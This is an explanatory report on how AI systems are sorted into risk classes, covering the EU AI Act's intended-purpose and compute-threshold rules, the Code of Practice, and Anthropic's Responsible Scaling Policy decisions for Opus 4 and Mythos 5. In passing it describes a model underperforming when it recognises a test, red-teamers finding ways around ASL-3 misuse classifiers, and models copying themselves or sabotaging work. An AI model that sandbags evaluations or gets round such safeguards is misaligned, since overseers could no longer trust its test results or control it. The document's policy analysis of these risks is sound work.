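| OpenAI's proposal, 2022 | The provider excludes those uses, assesses misuse and takes reasonable measures | The provider omits one of the three |
| AI Act, 2024 | The intended purpose includes no listed use | The provider or a customer gives it a listed use |
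| Draft guidelines, 2026 | The provider limits the use clearly in all its materials | The provider presents the system as fit for almost anything, or promotes a listed use |

### What the 2026 draft says about terms of service

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they would still affect the classification of many chatbots. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Such a system would therefore be classed as high-risk even if its provider never mentions those uses.

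A provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose providers explicitly market their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, so such an exclusion may not keep them out of the high-risk class. To stay in the lower class, these providers would have to stop marketing their products for high-risk uses.

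This test avoids the fault OpenAI found in the Council's rule. A regulator can apply it by reading a provider's website and manuals, without asking what the provider knew, so a provider gains little by avoiding knowledge of misuse.

The Act separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. Under the draft, ranking job applicants with a general chatbot can count as either, depending on whether the provider has properly excluded that use. The chatbot performs the task equally well in both cases, so an exclusion that the provider doesn't enforce lowers the class without reducing the hazard. The test as drafted concerns what providers write and how they present the product. Toh and Jain's rule that a stated purpose may raise a class but not lower it would prevent this.

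### Who is responsible when the purpose changes

An employer that sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants changes the chatbot's intended purpose and makes it a high-risk system. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. A company also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

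The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must normally help the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specifies that this means supplying adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

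This puts responsibility on the company that chose the dangerous use, which seems fair, but that company probably knows the least about the model. An employer can test how the chatbot ranks its own applicants, but it can't see the training data, and a developer that has ruled out high-risk uses owes it no documentation. By clearly excluding those uses, the developer supports a lower class for its own product and ends its duty to assist. The employer may not even realise that it has become a provider.

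### The exemption that providers assess for themselves

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
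- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating personal traits such as their reliability or performance at work, never qualifies.

No authority approves the exemption in advance. The provider assesses its own system, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. An authority can ask for the documents later. This default is the opposite of the FDA's for new devices. A provider that judges its system exempt can sell it once it is registered, and a mistaken or self-serving judgment stands until someone checks it.

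The 2026 amendments made a provider's claim to exemption a little harder to check. They kept the registration duty but removed two items from the entry, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The public can still see which condition the provider relied on, but not the provider's reasoning.

Dividing a hiring system into modules, each narrow or preparatory, would be one way to misuse the exemption. To prevent this, the draft guidelines class the combination as a single system when its parts together influence a decision. The European Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. A module stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision.

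A study of the draft Act suggests that companies may often be unsure which class their AI systems fall into. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. So the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected between 5% and 15%.

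The 106 systems were not a random sample of European AI, and the study predates both the final wording of Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, which should settle some of the doubtful cases. Still, people who had studied the draft closely could not classify two in five of the systems, even though relying on a list is supposed to make the method easy to apply.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

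The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The original Act set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by then. So there is no record yet of how providers and regulators classify systems when the duties are in force.

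Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies if the provider sold even one unit of the same type and model before that date. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A provider that expects to be in the high-risk class therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the system safer.

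The amendments also narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments moved machinery to its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI to that regulation.

Two new bans do not depend on intended purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. An image generator is banned if producing such output is its intended purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Legislators evidently did not trust statements of purpose for this hazard, so they also used capability and residual risk. A provider can therefore keep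 a capable image generator on the market only while its safeguards stay adequate.

### The 10²⁵ presumption

The Act places general-purpose models "with systemic risk" in a higher class. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but they do not need permission to release them.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

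A common estimate for language models is about six operations for each parameter and each token of training data, where a token is a word or part of one:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also counts computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold merely by moving work out of the main training run.

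The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* allows the developer to argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof but can sell the model while the Commission decides. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the higher class.

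The Commission can also place a smaller model in the class. Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, along with autonomy and access to tools
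- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

The annex gives the criteria no weights and does not say how many a model must meet. Several concern size or popularity. An ordinary but widely used translation model might score highly on reach, while a small model trained on biological sequences might score highly only on its outputs. The Commission has discretion to apply the criteria sensibly, but developers can't easily predict its decisions.

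### Computation as a stand-in for severity

Training compute has practical advantages over purpose and capability. A developer knows the amount before release, because it had to plan and pay for the hardware. The figure stays the same if the company rewrites its marketing material or the model underperforms in a test. Regulators can also apply the threshold to a model that nobody has yet examined.

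Training computation is only an indirect measure of severity, because it is a rough guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. The recital calls it only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The amount of computation also doesn't show whether a model is better at chemistry or at poetry.

The approximation also gets worse over time. Suppose better methods each year halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. A developer could then match a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 with only 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which wouldn't trigger the presumption. Models can also gain ability by computing for longer while they answer, which the training total doesn't include. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the text as amended in July 2026. US compute thresholds have the same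 weakness.

Raising the compute threshold would not necessarily help. The preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that was among the best in 2024 may no longer qualify in 2026, although it could help an attacker just as much as before. The marginal-risk test described earlier has the same moving baseline. A fixed threshold at least keeps older models in the class if they exceed it.

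The threshold works best for deciding whom to examine first. Every model above it gets the same label, whether it is just over the threshold or was trained with a hundred times as much computation, so any finer ranking must use other criteria.

### The Code of Practice lets developers set the tiers

That ranking comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help developers meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament, following the code does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

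The Code asks developers to define separate tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though developers may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Developers must use tiers for four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must also leave a safety margin for limits and uncertainties in the evidence.

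The rule about an unreached tier keeps developers from placing every new model at the top of the scale, a familiar failure that makes the scale uninformative. But the Code doesn't say where the tiers should begin, so two developers could both follow it and still put equally capable models in different tiers.

It also reduces the work for a model that is as safe as an existing one. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time. The existing model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know it well enough to compare the two. The new model must then meet three conditions:

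- It introduces no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- It has no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

Among other savings, the developer can then do without independent outside evaluators for that risk.

This provision sensibly avoids repeating work when a developer releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already examined. Because the new model must not score higher, the provision also largely prevents risk from building up over a series of models that each add a little. Its weak point is the benchmark evidence, because low scores count in the developer's favour and a model that underperforms when it recognises a test would look safer than it is.

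The developer sets the tiers, runs the tests and decides which tier its model has reached, so it matters who inside the company can object. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the Code's requirement that developers assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Dividing these responsibilities makes it less likely that only the people who want to release a model will judge it. The people judging it may still all work for the developer, as Boeing's delegated engineers worked for Boeing.

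Outside supervision has only recently begun. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

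## Claude Opus 4: a higher class because the lower one could not be justified

The Code of Practice asks developers to define their own tiers, and some developers already had them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such scheme, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The voluntary policy matched a model's safeguards to its capabilities, and Anthropic promised to stop training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

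### The levels as Anthropic first designed them

Anthropic called its classes AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on US biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with dangerous biological materials. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) described the ASLs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | Protection for the weights | Protection in use |
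|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves | A usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting problems |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of acting and copying itself unaided | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat | Automatic detection of misuse, and experts who try and fail to get dangerous help before release |
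| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model.

The level was an inherent class, meaning that Anthropic assigned it based on a model's underlying knowledge and abilities. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole a model could almost certainly undo its safety training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

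Anthropic also avoided the problem of a rising baseline in marginal risk assessments. It compared a model with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models.

The biosafety comparison does not hold at the top of the scale, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the upper ASLs were for models that nobody had built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

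### A default rule that changed direction

In 2023, a model had to trigger a warning in a test before it moved to a higher class. Anthropic meant the warning to come early, by a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation needed to reach the same ability without better training methods). On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in the first year it did not design its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques.

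By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had shifted the burden of proof, requiring the company to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need ASL-4.

The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. A higher threshold covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had still not specified.

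### What the tests found

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the same level as their predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but according to its *System Card* (2025), the company could not rule out that further testing would show that the model had.

Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls rule-out tests. A low score shows that a model lacks an ability, but a high score doesn't establish that it has the ability. Rule-in tests can establish that, but they are much harder to run and typically need trials with people. Anthropic tested versions of the models without safeguards where it could, and its internal report covered scores from every version it had tested during training.

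| Evidence | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score with the model divided by score without it | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| Specialist questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 | Concern from 27 |
| Long biology tasks, first set | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules out; above 0.8 rules in |
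| Long biology tasks, second set | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 | The same |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for a weapons-related task. The group with only ordinary internet access scored an average of 25%, and the group that also had Opus 4 scored an average of 63%. The ratio of about 2.5 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, so strictly the model passed, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3.

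The margins of error support that decision. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, which, taken at face value, allows a ratio as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). The results were therefore consistent with both an acceptable ratio and one well above 5. However, every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic considers a written plan much weaker evidence than real-world success, for which an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence.

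The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one set of long tasks but slightly below Sonnet 3.7 on the specialist questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people had to grade the answers. Outside biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in some areas but also made mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. Some of the outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

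Anthropic did not apply its default rule to each test separately. Sonnet 4 scored between the two lines on both sets of long tasks, where Anthropic's own method called for further evaluation, but Anthropic still put it in the lower class. It relied on the specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, and on Sonnet 4's lower score in the planning trial, although that trial used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. The decision may well have been right, but it depended more on judgement than one would expect from the numerical lines.

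Anthropic did rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, as its policy required. The model did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the tests for that level, and Anthropic concluded that it was unlikely to help experts substantially. One of those tests had no clear threshold, so Anthropic compared the score with its predecessor's. It conceded that such comparisons can miss a threshold that is crossed gradually, and treated the result as weak evidence.

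### What the higher class required, and what it allowed

Under the ASL-3 safeguards, separate AI models now screen users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of content, at first only content about biological weapons. Anthropic also describes more than 100 security controls on the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so copying them out under these limits would take long enough that somebody would probably notice.

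In Anthropic's tests with single harmful requests, the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer about biology that Opus 4 had given without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that outside researchers and other testers who attacked the safeguards more persistently found a small number of potentially effective ways around them, which the company said it knew how to fix.

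The security requirement also became slightly easier to meet that month. Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Choosing the higher class also let Anthropic release Opus 4 sooner. The closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to test whether the model has crossed it. With the ASL-3 safeguards in place, the company could release Opus 4 before the tests were conclusive, and could remove the safeguards later if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The safeguards moderately increased computing costs and wrongly blocked some questions.

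### When doubt moves a model up

The case for this default rule is easy to state. Suppose the extra safeguards cost C whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent harm worth B if it is. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when

p × B > C, or p > C/B.

The ASL-3 safeguards imposed a moderate burden and might save thousands of lives, so even a small probability that they were needed was enough to justify them. Anthropic did not need to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous before applying them, and waiting for proof would have been a mistake.

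But the default rule changes what ASL-3 means. The class now includes models that nobody has managed to clear as well as any that really are dangerous, and the uncleared group grows as models improve and pass the easier tests. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the average expert on one specialist multiple-choice test while still at ASL-2, so tests like that can no longer separate the classes. The rule therefore brings back the maximum-severity problem, because the quick tests will eventually be unable to clear any strong model, and all of them will move up without positive evidence that any is dangerous.

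Numerical thresholds would not have removed the doubt. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggested starting ASL-3 at a hundredth of the annual risk, before safeguards, that marks ASL-4. If ASL-4 began at 1 in 10,000 a year, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in 1,000,000. This boundary is clearer in theory, but a trial with ten people in each group cannot show which side of it a model is on.

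Anthropic later called this condition the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

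Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act. But it could only say that it had not ruled out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed one. That was enough to justify more safeguards on its own model, but it was a weak argument for imposing them on other companies' models.

### Why version 3.0 dropped the ladder

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions were built around a rising series of ASLs. Version 3.0 dropped that structure and has an appendix of "notes" on ASLs instead. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place but removed the language committing it to pause.

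The default rule had been acceptable at ASL-3 because C was moderate, but at higher levels C could be enormous. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Under the old default, an inconclusive test could have forced a company that could not build the required safeguards to stop, perhaps for years, while its competitors continued.

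Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth, so it did not expect them to impose the same safeguards on everyone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argued that the people assessing a model had a strong reason to find that it had not crossed one of the upper thresholds. Declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have been very damaging and, in his view, of little benefit to the public. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund note that the incentive could have given outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

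Such pressure could matter in decisions like the one Anthropic made on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covered some of what crossing the threshold would have required. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a more demanding one.

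Anthropic moved Opus 4 to a higher class because of doubt, but it kept Opus 4.6 below the second threshold even as doubt grew. It may have had good grounds for treating them differently, since it believed it could still rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold, though outsiders have no easy way to check.

Karnofsky convincingly explains the source of the pressure, but his argument supports more than one remedy. The pressure existed because the same company assigned the class and bore the consequences. Anthropic reduced the consequences, which makes an honest answer easier to give but also means that less depends on it. Giving the decision to an outside body would have removed the conflict of interest and kept the consequences, if a competent body with the authority existed.

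### What took its place

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security against theft by states, for example, is now an industry recommendation. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals that it intends to grade itself on.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place, and estimates the overall risk. These reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. An assessor can now state how uncertain the evidence is instead of having to assign it to one of two classes. But the report's conclusions do not automatically trigger any particular safeguard.

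The policy also changed how Anthropic responds to competitors. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under both rules, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them. Williams and Freund point out that it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

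### Whether the old policy was a commitment

Critics replied that a company was never really committed to a policy if it drops the policy as it begins to constrain the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and he collected statements from both sides. When somebody complained that the old policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had answered that the conditions were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

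Anthropic's defenders point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger said he had described where the lines were without promising that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026, and that the new commitments still had some force.

These critics objected mainly to the breach of trust. People had taken jobs at Anthropic, or stopped opposing it, partly because they believed it would keep its commitment to pause. Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but held that the company should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before a model made a decision unavoidable.

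The critics are right that the constraint was weak. Anthropic wrote and applied its own default rule and could remove it, whereas a company with a new medical device cannot repeal the FDA rule that puts the device in Class III. Anthropic's rule did work once, when Opus 4 received safeguards that the company had not shown to be necessary, but complying was manageable then. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have followed the rule at ASL-4, because it removed the rule first.

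Williams and Freund reached a mixed verdict. They were rather negative at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. They added that if the underlying problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

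Their view of the policy improved as they studied the details. They had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new information about internal models, which no other leading developer provided in a structured way. Their main remaining objection was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy required independent review only in narrow circumstances.

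Anthropic did later pause, although no threshold required it to, and it can end the pause at its own discretion. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself, so the length of this pause will matter.

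## Claude Mythos 5: staying below the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic dropped its tiered safety levels in February 2026 but kept several capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers known weapons. It is similar to an earlier threshold for significant help to people with basic technical training, which Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons and mainly concerns well-funded teams that already have scientific training.

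For the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

### The June 2026 judgment

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model so far in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small number of vetted partners.

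Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as meeting CB-1 and judged that it did not meet CB-2, but called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It considered Mythos 5 close to the CB-2 threshold and thought the model might already be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas.

Most of the evidence came from experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated what they got (red teaming), and from timed exercises with other participants. Anthropic repeated part of this work in September for the next version, Mythos 5.1.

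| Evidence | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack planning | Five teams of three; moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps | No result reported |
| Chemical attack planning | Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet; moderate help | No result reported |
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Six biologists, each with an AI specialist; two of three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs | Five biologists, each with an AI specialist; specialist pairs slightly ahead |
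| Expert ratings | Two biology experts rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist or better | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology; one of three chemistry experts gave it 0 |

The three June exercises had about 37 participants in total. Automated tests added some evidence, including one in which Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people at predicting how biological sequences would perform.

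The crop exercise, a harmless stand-in for weapons work, gave the strongest sign of CB-2 abilities. Each pair had 16 hours to produce plans that independent graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took the generalists' success as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

Six pairs are too few to establish that. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five, and they could occasionally do so even if the specialists were somewhat better. Every pair had the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

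Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgment, as it would carry out a plan even after detecting a flaw. The company also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work, and because getting the best results from Mythos 5 still took a lot of expertise. These reasons are sensible, though an attacker with enough money could presumably hire some of that expertise.

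### Doubt counted upward for one class and downward for the other

Anthropic said it was not fully certain whether Mythos 5 met CB-1. It put the model in that class anyway, because its default was to do so unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It used the opposite default for CB-2, so a model near the threshold stayed below it.

The difference is clearest in how Anthropic treated missing evidence. It could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it did not know whether they would work. It listed this uncertainty among the limitations that supported the lower class, although under the rule it applied to CB-1, the same uncertainty would have supported the higher class.

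Anthropic put Opus 4 in the higher class under a default rule that it dropped in version 3.0. Under that rule, a model "near the border" could hardly have stayed below it.

### A new wording two weeks before the release

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the old text covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new text covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new definition requires that a well-resourced team be able to use the model to go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic suggests that "small" means hundreds, and that a well-resourced team might have millions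 of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

The company's stated reason was that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". The changelog gives no further explanation.

The revision made part of the threshold easier to meet. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's definitions, the old text required potential harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new text requires harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, so more weapons count. Anthropic also fixed the baseline at what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost", where a rising baseline weakens tests of marginal risk.

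However, the kind of help that counts became narrower, which mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which on an ordinary reading is significant help. It is less certain whether Mythos 5 would have met the whole old threshold, because the harm also had to be far worse than COVID-19.

The timing of the revision does not establish a motive, though it may look suspicious. The changelog does not mention Mythos 5, and a company with a vague threshold might well revise it shortly before having to apply it to a hard case.

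Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried about considering only that scenario. A model could also help a team that already has experts, by making the team faster or less likely to fail.

Anthropic's own risk estimate shows why this omission could matter. In its Risk Report of August 2026, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the company considered the probability that a given actor attempts to build a novel weapon (1% to 10%), that the attempt succeeds (1% to 10%), and that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident (5% to 20% per decade). Multiplying them gives

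risk per actor = P(attempt) × P(success) × P(use),

or between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall estimates he quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such actors. Mowshowitz thought several of these inputs too low, especially the probability of use.

A model that tripled an expert team's chance of success would triple the risk the team poses, even if it replaced none of the experts. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 would probably "materially increase" such a team's chances. The new threshold covers this kind of help only if the model also substitutes for a specialist.

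Mowshowitz objected more broadly to changing the rules at all. He now expects AI companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed one. He thought Anthropic's recent decisions were good, but wanted companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

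### Mythos 5.1 and the outside review

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and again judged that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It found modest gains in ability and the same two weaknesses. It also found two others: the model sometimes misreported the results of published research, and it gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses.

The results were less alarming than in June. No expert rated Mythos 5.1 as highly as a world-leading specialist, and the biology experts who had tested both versions rated the new one no higher than the old. In the crop exercise, the specialist pairs did slightly better than the generalists this time, but five pairs provide only weak evidence of whether the model had changed. Other results from the same exercise supported the higher class. The graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists',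 and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic was also cautious because the experts had used an earlier version of the model, without its usual training to refuse harmful requests. The company had assigned the lower class because of weaknesses that it suspected were more pronounced in that version, so it reported slightly less confidence in the result.

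Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. They were more critical of how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The method relied so heavily on a few experts' opinions that the reviewers doubted it would work for stronger models, which may leave less time for testing.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, in which the model matched top human performers, had underestimated its ability. The human participants had up to three hours, while the model had two hours and up to a million tokens, worth about $50 at list prices. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

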